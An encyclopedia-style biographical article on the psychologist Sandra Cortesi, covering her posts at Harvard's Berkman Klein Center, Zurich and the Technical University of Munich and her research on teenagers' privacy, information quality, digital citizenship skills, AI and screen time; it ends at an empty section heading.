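# Sandra Cortesi: career, research and public positions on young people and digital technology

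## How did Sandra Cortesi come to lead Youth and Media, and what posts does she hold now?

Sandra Cortesi (born 1983) is a Swiss psychologist who studies how young people use digital technology. She is an assistant professor at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). Before that she spent about fifteen years at Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society (formerly the Berkman Center), where she directed Youth and Media, a project on digital technology and young people aged about 12 to 18. She favors participatory research, in which the people being studied help set the questions, gather the material and interpret it.

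Urs Gasser, a scholar of information law, has been Cortesi's colleague at nearly every stage of her career. He employed her after her studies, took her with him to Harvard, oversaw her project there and published with her for more than a decade. He had been in Munich for three years when she arrived.

### From Basel to Harvard

Cortesi earned a bachelor's degree in psychology and a master's in general psychology and methodology at the University of Basel, according to a 2025 interview published by the Technical University of Munich. She focused on human-machine interaction, the study of how people deal with technical systems. She had moved from Colombia to Switzerland at eleven, and her household switched from a fax machine to a dial-up connection to keep in touch across the Atlantic, at a time when few Swiss homes had one. "Half the village came to chat online", she told the Swiss research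 magazine Horizons for a 2018 profile. Samanta Siegfried, who wrote the profile, attributed Cortesi's ease with each new platform partly to that early start.

After her degree, Cortesi became a research assistant to Gasser at the University of St. Gallen, where he taught law and directed the Research Center for Information Law. Gasser had come to Harvard's Berkman Center in 2002 as a teaching assistant to the law professor John Palfrey. According to *Urs Gasser*, a biography on the lecture site VideoLectures from his St. Gallen years, he then spent three years at the center as a research and teaching fellow, and was lead fellow on a multidisciplinary project about the shift from analog to online media. He kept a faculty fellowship there while he worked in Switzerland.

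In 2009 Gasser became the center's executive director, and several of his St. Gallen staff moved with him. Cortesi was 26. She told Horizons that her task was to ensure that "the perspective of young people remained constantly in the ...". Cortesi dated both her fellowship and her directorship of Youth and Media to 2009 in a statement on her Harvard blog from about 2019, and Horizons gave the same year. Nothing contradicts these accounts, though both date from about a decade later and probably come from her.

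As director she coordinated the project's policy, research and educational work and led the center's collaboration with UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency. With Gasser and the team, she also built what she called a "mixed methods, and global research infrastructure" for continuously tracking how teenagers' habits and attitudes change as platforms change, using several kinds of social research.

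Gasser was Cortesi's superior both as head of the whole center and, for a time, as principal investigator of Youth and Media, the academic responsible for the research project. Palfrey had also held the latter role. Gasser was also a regular co-author. The Berkman Klein Center lists 24 publications on its profile of Cortesi, and at least 20 of them also appear on its profile of Gasser. The shared entries run from a 2012 survey report on parents, teenagers and online privacy to a publication from 2025. The listings don't show how the work was divided, and Cortesi is the sole named author of a 2022 guide for companies on involving young people. Still, her published work from most of her Harvard years is hard to separate from her partnership with Gasser.

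Cortesi received her PhD in psychology from Basel in 2021, twelve years after she moved to Harvard, so she ran the project without a doctorate for most of her time there. None of her profiles at Munich, Harvard or Zurich gives the title or subject of her thesis.

### Gasser leaves, but not entirely

Gasser left his Harvard post in the summer of the same year, after twelve years. The Berkman Klein Center's *Urs Gasser to embark on new role across the Atlantic* (2021) announced that he would take up a new professorship of public policy, governance and innovative technology in Munich, where he would help to build a school of social science and technology. In the announcement, Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler, a member of the center's board, praised Gasser's "influential work on youth and digital media" as a model for combining social science with legal knowledge. Gasser did much of that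 work with Cortesi and her team.

Urs Gasser no longer runs the Berkman Klein Center, and his present Harvard title, "Co-Director", is almost certainly a board title. The center used it in April 2026, when it presented a new article by "Faculty Associate Sandra Cortesi and Co-Director Urs Gasser", and the heading of his profile, the Berkman Klein Center's *Urs Gasser*, includes the word "Director". The executive director leads the center day to day. A shorter biography from the center says Gasser held that post from 2009 to 2021 and remains on the board of directors. In June 2025 the Berkman Klein Center (2025) named Alex Pascal, a former national security and domestic policy official, as executive director from late July. Other professors on the board, including Benkler, also use "director" or "co-director" as a title.

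### Zurich

Cortesi then joined the University of Zurich's Department of Communication and Media Research (IKMZ) as an *Oberassistentin*, a postdoctoral rank that the university translates in her profile as Senior Research and Teaching Associate. The university's staff list includes her in the division of Eszter Hargittai, professor of Internet Use & Society.

Neither page gives a start date, but her first teaching nomination at IKMZ is from 2022, which fits an appointment soon after the doctorate. The two jobs overlapped, although the Munich interviewer called Zurich a "stopover" after Harvard. The team page for *Youth and Media*, a project of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, lists Cortesi as a Fellow in Cambridge and a senior associate in Zurich at the same time, and the two research assistants it lists were master's students at Zurich.

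At the University of Zurich, IKMZ nominated her for best research seminar in 2022 and best lecture in 2023, and gave her the award for best research seminar in 2024. In 2025 she was on the shortlist for the university-wide award for best teaching.

The remaining entry for 2025 is for best lecture at IKMZ, and two Technical University of Munich pages record it differently. *Prof. Dr. Sandra Cortesi*, her entry in the directory of professors, lists a nomination, while *Sandra Cortesi*, her profile at the university's Institute for Advanced Study, lists an award. The two lists agree on every other item, so probably one contains a mistake or only one was updated after the result came out. IKMZ gave the prize, so Zurich's own record would settle the matter. Until then, it is safe to say she was at least a nominee.

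It is less clear whether she still works at the University of Zurich. In the 2025 interview, TUM treated the post as her previous job. That same year, Blöchlinger's *Social Media Can Make You Happy*, an article for the University of Zurich's news site, introduced Cortesi as a current senior associate there. In April 2026, TUM's press release *Report on digital safety for children and youths* stated that she is "also" a Senior Research and Teaching Associate at Zurich. Zurich's staff list still included her in May 2026, and her profile was still online in August.

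Cortesi probably keeps some formal tie to Zurich, though how much work it involves and whether she still teaches there are unknown. The press release is the stronger evidence. Her present employer issued it more than a year after she moved and had no obvious reason to add a second university by mistake, unless the press office copied an old biography. Zurich's own profile is weaker evidence because it still describes her as a Fellow at Harvard, a title she gave up in 2024, and nobody seems to have revised it since.

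### Munich

On February 1, 2025, Cortesi took up a new professorship at the Technical University of Munich, the Assistant Professorship of Participation and Diversity in Digital Societies. Her full title is Rudolf Mössbauer Assistant Professor, and the post is tenure-track, meaning it can lead to a permanent chair. The professorship is in the Department of Health and Sport Sciences, which is part of Medicine and Health.

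This changes her relation to Gasser. Both are now professors, and she has her own chair, staff and budget line outside the TUM School of Social Sciences and Technology, where he is dean. They still collaborate closely. Gasser is also rector of the Munich School of Politics and Public Policy, which houses the TUM Think Tank, a unit that brings researchers together with government, business and civil society. Both of Cortesi's new labs are partnerships with the Think Tank, and she and Gasser led a project there, Frontiers in Digital Child Safety, on designing digital products that are safer for children.

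Cortesi gave her reasons for the move in the 2025 interview and did not name Gasser as one. She said that Harvard and Zurich both lean toward the humanities and social sciences, while at a technical university she could work with engineers and medical researchers. She said the deciding factor was the university's openness to applied, interdisciplinary and participatory research.

She spent her first months mainly on teaching. In 2025 she offered two modules, both for master's students and doctoral candidates from any of the university's schools:

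- *Children, Well-Being and Digital Technologies* covers growing up with digital technology, from friendship and learning to work, and what AI changes in each. Students develop ideas for research projects of their own in workshops.
- *Lost in Translation? Transforming Research Into Policy and Practice* is about what happens to findings after publication. Students practice gathering and presenting evidence, and discussing it with the people who might act on it.

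By mid-2025 Cortesi had a team of one research associate and three doctoral students. They were setting up the Youth and Media Lab and the Creativity Lab, and supporting a nationally representative study of AI use in Switzerland. The Youth and Media Lab keeps the name and age group of the Harvard project. The Technical University of Munich also includes "other underrepresented communities" in her research group's remit on its page *Participation and Diversity in Digital Societies*, and Cortesi has named women, people with migration backgrounds and Indigenous groups as examples.

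The Creativity Lab's first partner was the Lenbachhaus, a Munich art museum. Cortesi ran the museum's *Workshop Happy Places* with Anyu Jiang and Camila Hidalgo. Participants were invited to collect textures, images, sounds and memories from the museum's Kunstbau gallery and nearby public spaces. They would then feed this material into AI tools such as text-to-image generators, turn it into their own physical or digital "happy place", and explore the results together.

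### When did the Harvard directorship end?

Cortesi no longer directs Youth and Media at Harvard. A TUM press release of April 7, 2026 described her as a Munich professor who had previously done research at Harvard and is now a Faculty Associate there, meaning a scholar with a job elsewhere who keeps an affiliation with the center. Harvard used the same title for her that month, and both of her Munich profiles put the directorship in the past tense. *New paper questions effectiveness of under-16 social media ban* (2026), published the same day as the press release by the Australian trade publication Mediaweek, introduced her as the project's director, but her employer and the center are far better placed to know than a trade publication summarizing a journal article.

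Harvard's own website is inconsistent, though. The Youth and Media team page still lists Cortesi as director, but it also lists Elisabeth Sylvan as the center's interim executive director, so the text was written before Pascal arrived in July 2025. It is probably older than Cortesi's change of title in 2024, since it lists her as a Fellow.

In early December 2026, the Berkman Klein Center's directory, *People*, had a single line on her: "Sandra Cortesi is the Director of the Youth and Media Lab." This could refer to the Munich lab, which has that name, or to the Harvard project, which used it first, as an old biography on the related site Digitally Connected shows. The Munich lab is more likely, because the directory identifies many of its affiliates by their jobs at other institutions.

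The best estimate is that Cortesi stopped being director in 2024, though no source gives an exact date. The last firmly dated Harvard item that calls her director is from December 2022. She became a Faculty Associate in 2024, and the Munich interviewer spoke of "15 years at Harvard", which also ends in 2024 if counted from 2009.

The project's team page lists Christopher Bavitz, a clinical professor at Harvard Law School, as principal investigator, succeeding Gasser and Palfrey. He may well still hold that role, but the page is too old to confirm it, and it lists no director after Cortesi.

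| Dates | Post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| Until 2009 | Research assistant to Urs Gasser | University of St. Gallen |
| 2009 to about 2024 | Fellow; director of Youth and Media | Berkman Klein Center, Harvard |
| From 2022 or earlier; still listed in 2026 | Senior Research and Teaching Associate | IKMZ, University of Zurich |
| Since 2024 | Faculty Associate | Berkman Klein Center, Harvard |
| Since February 1, 2025 | Assistant professor | Technical University of Munich |

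### Other affiliations

Cortesi is also an Adjunct Researcher in Communication at BI Norwegian Business School, according to her Harvard profile, which still listed the post in January 2026. The profile gives no dates for it, and neither of her Munich profiles includes it. She has also sat on the board of trustees of the Nexa Center, an internet research center in Turin. The center's biography, *Sandra Cortesi*, refers to Gasser as Harvard's executive director, so it dates from 2021 at the latest, and she may have left the board since.

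According to TUM, Cortesi has advised governments, UNICEF, UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union, the Council of Europe and the OECD. Most of her advisory work is undated, but for twelve weeks from late September 2018 she advised the Swiss newspaper *20 Minuten* on its Youth Lab, in which editors invited 25 people aged 14 to 16 to say what they thought of the news media and what they wanted from it.

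## What did Youth and Media find out about young people online?

The lab at *20 Minuten* resembled the way Cortesi already worked at Harvard. "As an adult, you often can't grasp what topics are relevant" to teenagers, she told Horizons, so Youth and Media involved them in its work. From the age of 16, they could apply to join the research team or work there as summer interns. In the afternoons, Cortesi's office was open to young people as a meeting place. She also visited schools, and her team ran focus groups, guided discussions with a handful of participants.

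### Asking teenagers

Cortesi and the editors of *20 Minuten* wanted to use their lab to learn how young people's digital habits and preferences could guide the newspaper's products and services. The newspaper hoped this would help it keep a future audience and compete for future staff. They also wanted to learn how it could be a reliable companion for teenagers online, including by helping them judge information.

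The adults seem to have chosen these questions beforehand, so the lab was closer to a long consultation than to fully participatory research. A group of 25 can tell editors things they hadn't thought of, but it can't show how many Swiss teenagers would agree. Teenagers who are willing to give up time for a newspaper are also probably not typical of those who never read it.

In *Youth Participation in a Digital World* (2021), Cortesi, Hasse and Gasser sorted youth participation into four models: youth labs, spaces for learning and designing together, youth boards, and participatory research. They drew on a 2020 global online consultation of young people and on several pilots. For each model, they described what the adults and the young people do, common obstacles, and how to start.

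Cortesi's 2022 guide, *15 Ways to Engage Youth Within Your Company and Why You Should Do It*, applied the same idea to business. She argued that young people aged 12 to 18 want a say in decisions that will shape their future, and that their input matters most on new technologies. Four years earlier, she had suggested several options to Horizons, including an advisory board of young people, a room where they can meet, and a digital platform for discussing their needs with decision-makers. Both publications are practical guides. Finding out whether a youth board improves a company's decisions would require comparing companies with and without one.

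### From credibility to information quality

In February 2012, Gasser, Cortesi, Momin Malik and Ashley Lee published a review of research on how people aged 18 and under find, judge and produce information online. Price's *New Research Paper* (2012) listed it at 150 pages, and Harvard Law School described it as a synthesis of more than three years of the team's work. According to the Berkman Center's announcement of the review, *Youth and Digital Media*, the four drew mainly on library and information science, sociology and education, with some ethnographic studies, in which researchers observe people in their everyday surroundings.

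*Information Quality, Youth, and Media*, an interim account of the review in Youth Media Reporter, argues that research on credibility, or whether a source deserves belief, is too narrow. Advocates of media education sometimes assumed that students could find information. The concept of credibility also worked badly for younger children. Miriam Metzger and Andrew Flanagin, who ran a large study of children and credibility, had found that those under 11 did not understand it well enough to take part. And young people were producing and sharing information as well as reading it. A teenager who sends a friend a link has judged it worth sending, even if only because it is funny.

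The paper replaces credibility with information quality, meaning how well information serves a given person for a given purpose. The same article can be high quality for one reader and low quality for another, depending on what each already knows and how much time they have. Speed and convenience also affect quality. The paper calls this approach "relativistic", but truth still matters, since information that clashes with experience loses quality.

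The researchers discussed an awkward case that this raises. A student rushing through an assignment she does not care about uses whatever information is most convenient. Judged purely by behavior, that information is good because she chose it over the alternatives, but it may well fall short of adult standards such as reliability. The researchers also wanted a standard for how people *ought* to weigh convenience against consistency and other qualities, and they saw teaching it as the job of information literacy. Teachers have to rely mostly on that standard, but the interim account left open how to set the weights.

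Their model follows information through a process instead of grading a finished page:

1. **Search.** A young person looks for something. The way they search limits the quality of everything afterwards, because they cannot evaluate a page they never find.
2. **Evaluation.** They judge what they have found by quick cues and rules of thumb, especially a site's visual and interactive elements.
3. **Creation.** They make something themselves, which can be anything from a post on a friend's wall to fan fiction or a remixed video.
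4. **Sharing.** They pass material on. The skills they pick up by making and sharing things can then improve how they search and evaluate.

The interim account also counted taking in the information and applying it as steps.

The center's announcement included the finding that skills from personal and social life online can help with learning at school. The review itself qualified this finding, noting that skills young people develop for their own purposes sometimes do not transfer to school or do not suit it. It also found that the success of programs to teach searching, evaluating or creating had depended heavily on local circumstances.

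In the interim account, the idea that making things affects how young people handle information was still a hypothesis. A literature review can collect support for it, but can do little to establish cause and effect if the underlying studies don't. Teenagers who make videos may already have been better at searching before they started.

### The surveys with Pew

To get national figures, Youth and Media worked with the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organization, and the two published five reports between November 2012 and August 2013. The figures below on smartphones, apps and privacy all come from one telephone survey in the summer of 2012, so they are out of date.

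According to the methods chapter of Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media, and Privacy* (May 2013), a polling firm interviewed 802 teenagers aged 12 to 17 and their parents, in English and Spanish, by landline and cell phone. The firm deliberately called more numbers in areas with many Black and Latino residents, then weighted the answers to match the national population, which made the results less precise. The pollsters put the "design effect" at 1.69, meaning that the 802 interviews were about as precise as 475 from a simple random sample. The margin of error was 4.5 percentage points either way, instead of about 3.5.

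Cortesi co-authored the reports, but her team's own contribution was the focus groups. Between February and April 2013, the team led 24 of them around Boston, in Los Angeles and Santa Barbara, and in Greensboro, North Carolina. Each lasted 90 minutes, including a short questionnaire. There were 156 participants aged 11 to 19, though another passage in the same chapter gives 137. Pew had run two small online groups before the survey to help shape its questions. The team's groups met after the survey, so they could only help explain the answers.

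Madden, Lenhart and colleagues (2013) reported in *Teens and Technology 2013* that 37% of teenagers had a smartphone, up from 23% a year earlier. A quarter of teenagers went online mostly by phone, compared with 15% of adults. Among those aged 14 to 17, 34% of girls and 24% of boys did so, although both were equally likely to own a smartphone.

Teenagers were also putting more about themselves on social media than in 2006, according to the Berkman Center:

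| Posted on their profile | 2006 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| A photo of themselves | 79% | 91% |
| School name | 49% | 71% |
| City or town | 61% | 71% |
| Email address | 29% | 53% |
| Cell phone number | 2% | 20% |

Teenage life online has changed a great deal since then. By autumn 2024, 95% of American teenagers had access to a smartphone (Pew Research Center, *Teens and Internet, Device Access Fact Sheet*, 2025). A year later, 40% were online "almost constantly" and 64% used AI chatbots (Pew Research Center, *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*, 2025).

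Focus groups added to what the 2012 survey showed about Facebook. Nearly eight in ten online teenagers in the survey had a profile there, but Cortesi, quoted in Help Net Security's *Teens are into online sharing, but are also more privacy-aware*, said the groups had revealed "complex and often negative feelings about Facebook interactions". Many participants treated the site as an obligation. They also repeatedly mentioned Instagram and Snapchat, which few teenagers used at the time of the survey. Pew Research Center cautioned at the time that neither the survey nor the groups gave any sign of a mass exodus from Facebook. That was right for 2013, but the share of teenagers using Facebook later fell from 71% in 2014–15 to 31% in 2025.

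In a June 2013 interview, Cortesi said her "personal feeling" from the focus groups was that teenagers from middle-income families managed their social media presence least carefully. The methods chapter gives good reason to doubt this. Many participants did not know their parents' level of education, so the team had no confidence in its measure of social background. In Boston and Los Angeles, the team had also recruited mainly from schools serving poorer students.

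### Do teenagers care about privacy?

Cortesi says young people do care about privacy, but they mean something different by it than older people do. She told Horizons in 2018 that in nine years of research, "no one has yet told me that their privacy was ...". In her account, young people think about who around them should see what, while older people think more about keeping their data from institutions.

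She had put it more sharply in the 2013 MediaShift interview, *Pew Report on Teens and Social Media Looks at Privacy, Race*. Teenagers, she said, seemed to "know and care very much when it matters" but not otherwise. It mattered with parents, teachers, college admissions officers, and peers they wanted to impress. It rarely mattered with advertisers, because few teenagers had suffered harm they could trace to a company's use of their data.

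Much of the survey is consistent with this. Only 9% of teenagers on social media were "very" concerned about businesses or advertisers getting their data, while 60% of those on Facebook kept their profile to friends only. This also helps explain the rise in sharing, since a phone number that only friends can see is not public. According to the Berkman Klein Center, 46% of parents of online teenagers were "very" concerned about what advertisers could learn about their child, though they were asked a different question.

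The app figures fit less neatly with the idea that teenagers don't care about third parties. In *Teens and Mobile Apps Privacy*, Madden, Lenhart and colleagues (2013) found that 58% of teenagers had downloaded apps. Of these app users, 51% had avoided an app over privacy concerns, and 26% had uninstalled one because it was collecting personal information they did not want to share. One explanation is that an app asks for data openly, when the user can refuse, while advertising on a social network works out of sight. Cortesi's formula can account for this, since the request evidently "mattered", but the formula is hard to test because it can account for almost any result.

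Among app users, 59% of girls and 37% of boys had turned off location tracking because they worried about others' access to the information. These "others" could just as easily be parents or strangers as companies. In *Teens and Mobile Apps Privacy*, the Berkman Center's announcement of the findings, lead author Mary Madden said teenagers realized that phones could be used to monitor their whereabouts.

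Cortesi's view is weakest where it contrasts teenagers with adults. The 2012 survey is good evidence that teenagers guard their privacy from people they know, but much weaker evidence that adults are different. Pew noted that most adults also lacked strong concerns about companies' access to their data, though a persistent minority worried a lot. The researcher danah boyd, whom MediaShift interviewed alongside Cortesi, called teenagers and adults "equally clueless and ambivalent".

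Cortesi's view seems to have shifted a little. In 2013 she said teenagers had few reasons to think about third parties. By 2018 she said many worried about their data being collected but lacked "any adequate alternatives" to the services that collected it. On that account, continuing to use a platform does not prove indifference. It isn't clear whether teenagers had changed or she had come to understand them differently, and the 2012 survey can't settle it.

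### Children's rights and the news

Youth and Media also looked at young people outside the United States, mainly through UNICEF. In April 2014 the Berkman Center and UNICEF held an international symposium at Harvard on children and digital media, particularly in the Global South. The symposium covered unequal access, safety, privacy, skills and civic participation, and launched Digitally Connected, a network of researchers, practitioners, officials, companies and young people.

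Gasser and Cortesi's essay collection of the same name followed in 2015. They planned to combine short reflections by people who had attended with stories, art and digital media that young people submitted about their lives online in response to ten prompts. The collection is useful for hearing from places that American surveys leave out, but it cannot show what is typical anywhere because contributors chose to answer an open call.

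In 2017 Cortesi and Gasser wrote a chapter on children's rights and digital technologies. It introduces a debate that was then fairly new and makes some general observations, so it is useful as an overview but not as a source of data on children.

Their work on news began with a 2013 brief that set out different ways to understand "news" and "news literacy", to start a discussion among organizations receiving grants in the field. Two publications followed in 2015. *Youth and Online News* was a set of short essays by friends and colleagues, many of them personal observations. In *Youth Online and News*, an article in the *International Journal of Communication*, Cortesi and Gasser took a "phenomenological" view of diversity, which starts from people's own experience.

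The two have similar titles but carry different weight. An academic journal normally has outside scholars review an article before accepting it, while a research center can publish its own essays and reports without that review. Cortesi's Harvard profile labels only the 2015 article on news as a journal article. The reports with Pew did not appear in a journal either, but Pew published its methods in detail and, for the technology report, the question wording, so readers can check much of the work themselves.

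## What does Cortesi say young people need to learn, and where does AI come in?

In *Youth and Digital Citizenship+ (Plus)*, Cortesi, Hasse and colleagues (2020) compared 35 existing frameworks describing the skills people need for digital life. The Youth and Media team had been making lessons for teenagers for years before it set out what such lessons should cover, and it wanted to know if its own had gaps. Governments, nonprofits and researchers also kept asking how media literacy differed from news literacy, or whether "digital citizenship" was mainly about safety.

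### Seventeen areas

"Digital citizenship+" is the team's name for the skills young people need to participate fully in a digital world. The researchers were uneasy with the older term "digital citizenship", partly because adults' ideas dominate discussions of young people as citizens, but they kept it and added the plus.

They searched databases for frameworks, mostly from the previous decade. They kept those that suited ages 12 to 18 and had led to something concrete, such as teaching materials, a study or a law. Sorting the contents of these 35 produced about 25 areas of life. The team compared them with its own work and, with the center's fellows, staff and 2017 summer interns, added 15 more, including AI and the digital economy. Group sessions and a reading of the research literature then reduced the 40 areas to 17:

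| Group | Areas |
|---|---|
| Participation | Digital access; digital literacy; content production; security; law |
| Empowerment | Civic and political engagement; context; information quality; media literacy |
| Engagement | Digital economy; data; computational thinking; artificial intelligence |
| Well-being | Privacy and reputation; identity exploration and formation; positive and respectful behavior; safety and well-being |

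"Context" is the ability to understand a situation's cultural and social background, especially where it involves underrepresented groups. "Computational thinking" covers the concepts and habits of programming, such as breaking a task into steps.

The list reflects one research center's judgment. People around Harvard chose the 15 extra areas, and another group would probably have chosen differently. Some areas also overlap heavily. For example, the team defined both information quality and digital literacy as being able to find, interact with, evaluate, create and reuse information. The overlap matters little to a teacher looking for a lesson, but it would be a problem for anyone trying to test each skill separately.

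A suggested math exercise shows how one area, information quality (the idea from the team's 2012 review), can be taught. Students start with a news story that contains a misleading statistic. They trace the figure to its source, look for it in other stories and make a timeline of where it appeared. Then they discuss why each outlet might have used it and what effect it had. The exercise gives students practice in searching for and evaluating information, and shows them how a number spreads.

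The comparison also showed weaknesses in the field. Most frameworks concentrated on risks, such as threats to safety and privacy. More than half covered civic engagement, information quality and content production, but few covered data, AI or the digital economy. Few of their makers had involved teenagers, and few had published evidence that their programs worked.

One exception was the DQ Institute, which surveyed children aged 8 to 12 in 29 countries about its eight-week online course. It reported that their "digital intelligence" score rose 10% and their exposure to online risks fell 15%. But the institute was assessing its own course, and most of the children were younger than those Cortesi studies. Cortesi and colleagues recommended counting who takes part, grading what young people make and asking them about the experience, but gave no results for their own lessons in that discussion.

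### Lessons in more than 40 languages

The lessons are on the Digital Citizenship+ Resource Platform, a free collection of more than 100 activities, podcasts, visualizations and other tools. Most of them are older than the 2020 report. The platform, then called the Digital Literacy Resource Platform, already had over 100 tools in August 2018, so the seventeen areas mainly gave structure to an existing collection.

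Young people helped design some of the material. In 2016 and 2017 the team worked with youth organizations around Boston on four "playlists", or sequences of activities. The young participants chose themes, goals and audiences, then built and tested prototypes. Their feedback led to a playlist on job hunting.

The translations came through Facebook. In August 2018 the company put 18 of the lessons into its new Digital Literacy Library for educators. The Berkman Klein Center's *Sharing Learning Tools for Youth Digital Life* (2018) said translations into over 40 languages would follow within weeks, while Facebook's *A New Resource for Educators* (2018) promised 45 languages besides English. Both Facebook's Safety Center and the Harvard platform hosted the lessons. A later page about the platform, the Berkman Klein Center's *Digital Literacy Resource Platform*, gives the figure as over 35 languages.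 Either the plan fell short or Harvard hosted only some of the translations.

It is unclear who paid for the translations. Facebook is the most likely, since they were for its library, but neither Facebook nor Harvard is on record as having paid.

The media literacy scholar Renee Hobbs criticized the partnership in Education Week (2018), saying the lessons left out the subjects Facebook could explain better than anyone, including algorithms, targeted advertising and what a platform learns by tracking its users. Cortesi replied that Facebook's selection was "only a subset" of the tools available, and Harvard's platform did have material on algorithms and AI. She was defending her team's collection, but she didn't answer Hobbs's complaint about Facebook, which had chosen the 18 lessons. Hobbs later reviewed draft sections of the 2020 report, and the team thanked her for it.

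### AI before ChatGPT

Cortesi's main publication on AI, *Youth and Artificial Intelligence* (Hasse, Cortesi and colleagues, 2019), came out three and a half years before ChatGPT. At the time, most teenagers encountered AI through features such as Netflix recommendations and Google search completions.

The 21-page paper looks at how AI might affect young people's schooling, well-being, future jobs, privacy, safety, creative work and entertainment. It draws on recent literature and examples, and the team did not intend it to be comprehensive. Its main product is a set of questions. Cortesi presented several of them in an undated slide deck, *Youth and AI*, from about the same time:

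- **Education:** How can teachers, especially in poorer communities, get the training and support to use AI thoughtfully?
- **Health:** How can AI services that diagnose or treat mental illness allow for cultural differences in how young people express distress?
- **Work:** How will AI change the way young people see their possible careers?

On privacy, she pointed out that US law mostly lets parents, and sometimes schools, consent to the collection of young people's data. The young people themselves have few or no legal rights to accept or refuse.

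The researchers recommended in general terms that policymakers, teachers and parents ask better questions and help young people use AI for learning, creativity and well-being. In her slides, Cortesi also called for young people to be partners in shaping AI, because they "have the most at stake" and rarely had a part in the discussion. She and her colleague Amar Ashar had made a related argument in a 2018 article, warning that the few companies leading AI development drew on too narrow a range of disciplines, cultures and social classes.

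In her question about teachers, Cortesi imagined schools bringing AI to students, but teenagers mostly started using it without waiting for their schools. Britebound's *Teens and the AI Future* (2026) found that 83% of American teenagers used AI tools, but only 36% said their school taught them enough about AI. *Supporting Young People's Well-Being in an Age of AI* (Finnegan, 2026) reports that in Europe, 88% of those aged 13 to 15 and 96% of those aged 16 to 18 used AI for learning and creative tasks at least a couple of times a week. For *Generative AI from the Perspective of Young People* (2026), Thiel, Lampert and Memis interviewed 15 Germans aged 13 to 18 and found that they were learning to use AI largely on their own, with only sporadic guidance from adults. Fifteen interviews can't show how common that is, but the American figures suggest a similar lack of guidance.

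The question about careers has held up better. In a 2026 BBC survey of 4,500 people aged 13 to 16, 36% worried that AI would eliminate the career they were planning, according to Compare the Cloud's *AI Anxiety Among Teens as 36% Worry It Will Take Their Jobs*. Doctor, engineer and teacher were still the most popular choices. AI seems to have made many teenagers anxious about their career plans, but it is less clear that it has changed those plans.

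The slides also included a warning about faked videos of politicians. The German teenagers' worries included a danger much closer to their own lives, AI-generated nude pictures.

The 2020 definition of AI skills is also dated. It covers understanding the algorithms in the platforms one uses and the ethical debates around them, but not deciding how much work to hand over to AI, which students now have to do with every assignment. Thiel and colleagues distinguished students who delegated a task to AI from those who used it to support their own learning. Other areas on Cortesi's list, such as information quality, do cover checking what a chatbot produces.

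### Advising UNICEF and Colombia

In November 2019, Cortesi told a session of the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum that most research on AI ignored child safety and children's rights, according to Digital Watch's *Developing policy guidelines for AI and child rights* (2019). She also wrote in her slides that national AI plans did not mention children and that statements of AI ethics did not mention them specifically.

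UNICEF was already trying to fill that gap through a two-year project with the Finnish government. The Berkman Klein Center was one of several collaborators. UNICEF released its draft guidance for governments and companies on September 16, 2020, and took public comments for a month. Nolan's summary, *Policy guidance on AI for children*, lists nine requirements, starting with support for children's development and well-being.

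Cortesi advised on the guidance but did not write it. Dignum, Pigmans and colleagues wrote *Policy guidance on AI for children* (2020) and thanked her and Gasser, as members of the expert advisory board, for "overall project support and inputs". The Berkman Klein Center's *Draft Policy Guidance on AI for Children* (2020) credits the two of them, along with their colleagues Ryan Budish and Alexa Hasse, with informing the draft. Nobody has published which suggestions were Cortesi's.

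In December 2020 the Berkman Klein Center reported that its policy advice program had hosted an expert review of Colombia's ethical framework for AI, with a focus on youth. President Iván Duque Márquez launched the framework and Gasser gave the keynote speech. The center lists the event on Cortesi's profile, so she probably took part, but the entry doesn't specify her role.

### Generative AI and schools

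Cortesi was commenting on generative AI by December 7, 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release, when Forbes quoted her in an article about an Amazon Alexa feature that makes up bedtime stories for children. The center's listing confirms that she commented but doesn't include her opinion of the feature.

In the 2025 Zurich interview, Cortesi told Blöchlinger that young people could use ChatGPT to practice divergent thinking, which means looking for many different ideas instead of one right answer. Her example was asking it to combine two seemingly unrelated notions, such as order and chaos. The student still has to do something with the surprising ideas the chatbot produces.

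According to the same article, Cortesi identified skills in seventeen areas "that young people develop when they use social media". If this refers to the 2020 list, the description is overstated, because the list covers what young people need to learn and the team did not measure whether social media teaches it.

Her fullest statements on AI in schools still date from around 2019 and 2020. She and her co-authors suggested introducing the basic ideas of AI from primary school, partly through math, where children can collect data and look for patterns. They wanted ethics taught alongside the technical material. Her slides also mentioned AI tutors as a new way of learning.

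There is much less on record from her since ChatGPT's release. In 2023 she was one of four advisers on a Center for Democracy and Technology report about how schools should buy mental health technology. She has also proposed that schools and pupils create online safety lessons together. She did not take a position in either case on questions such as whether students should write essays with a chatbot.

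Better data may come from the Swiss study of AI use that her Munich team was supporting in 2025. Cortesi did not name the study or give findings in her interview with the Technical University of Munich, and no published results can be firmly tied to it. *Generative AI and Career Choices* (2026) appears to be a separate study. It reports an experiment on how over 7,000 Swiss adolescents aged around 15 value working with generative AI in their future jobs.

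### Does screen time matter?

Cortesi's best-known advice to parents is to worry less about how many hours their children spend on screens. A highlighted quotation in the Zurich article has her saying that a good attitude to life depends on an active lifestyle, "not the amount of screen time". The main text has a milder version, in which screen time is not the *primary* factor. By "active" she means commenting, making things, learning or joining a community, online or off.

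The milder version is easier to defend. The best objection to the stronger version is based on Cortesi's own point that platforms such as TikTok and Instagram are built to hold attention for as long as possible. If so, teenagers don't freely choose between active and passive use. Someone who opens an app to post a drawing may still be scrolling two hours later, which leaves less time for sleep or homework regardless of what they do in the app.

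Daniel Süss, the media psychologist interviewed with her, gave some evidence for the objection. Young people in his research project often decided for themselves that they were using social media too much, and some disabled profiles before exams, so the amount evidently mattered to them. But they also noticed the problem and dealt with it, which is the self-control Cortesi hopes to encourage. Süss also cited a long-running Swiss study in which adolescents mainly connected online with people they also met in daily life, so their time online was often time with friends.

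None of this compares the well-being of teenagers with different hours and habits. Even a study that did would have to account for the possibility that happier teenagers are more inclined to comment and create. Cortesi is probably right that an hour spent editing a video differs from an hour of scrolling, and a parent who only counts minutes will miss that difference. But the evidence she and Süss offered doesn't show that the number of hours is unimportant.

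## Why does Cortesi prefer safer design to social media bans?

Cortesi's objection to social media bans resembles her advice on screen time. A ban, like a limit on hours, controls a teenager's access but doesn't change the product. She would rather companies redesign their products and teenagers learn to use them with help from software, friends and adults.

She and Gasser made this case in *Digital child safety at the frontier*, an article published in *Science* in April 2026. The article came out of Frontiers in Digital Child Safety, a project they had led together.

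### A year of reading and meetings

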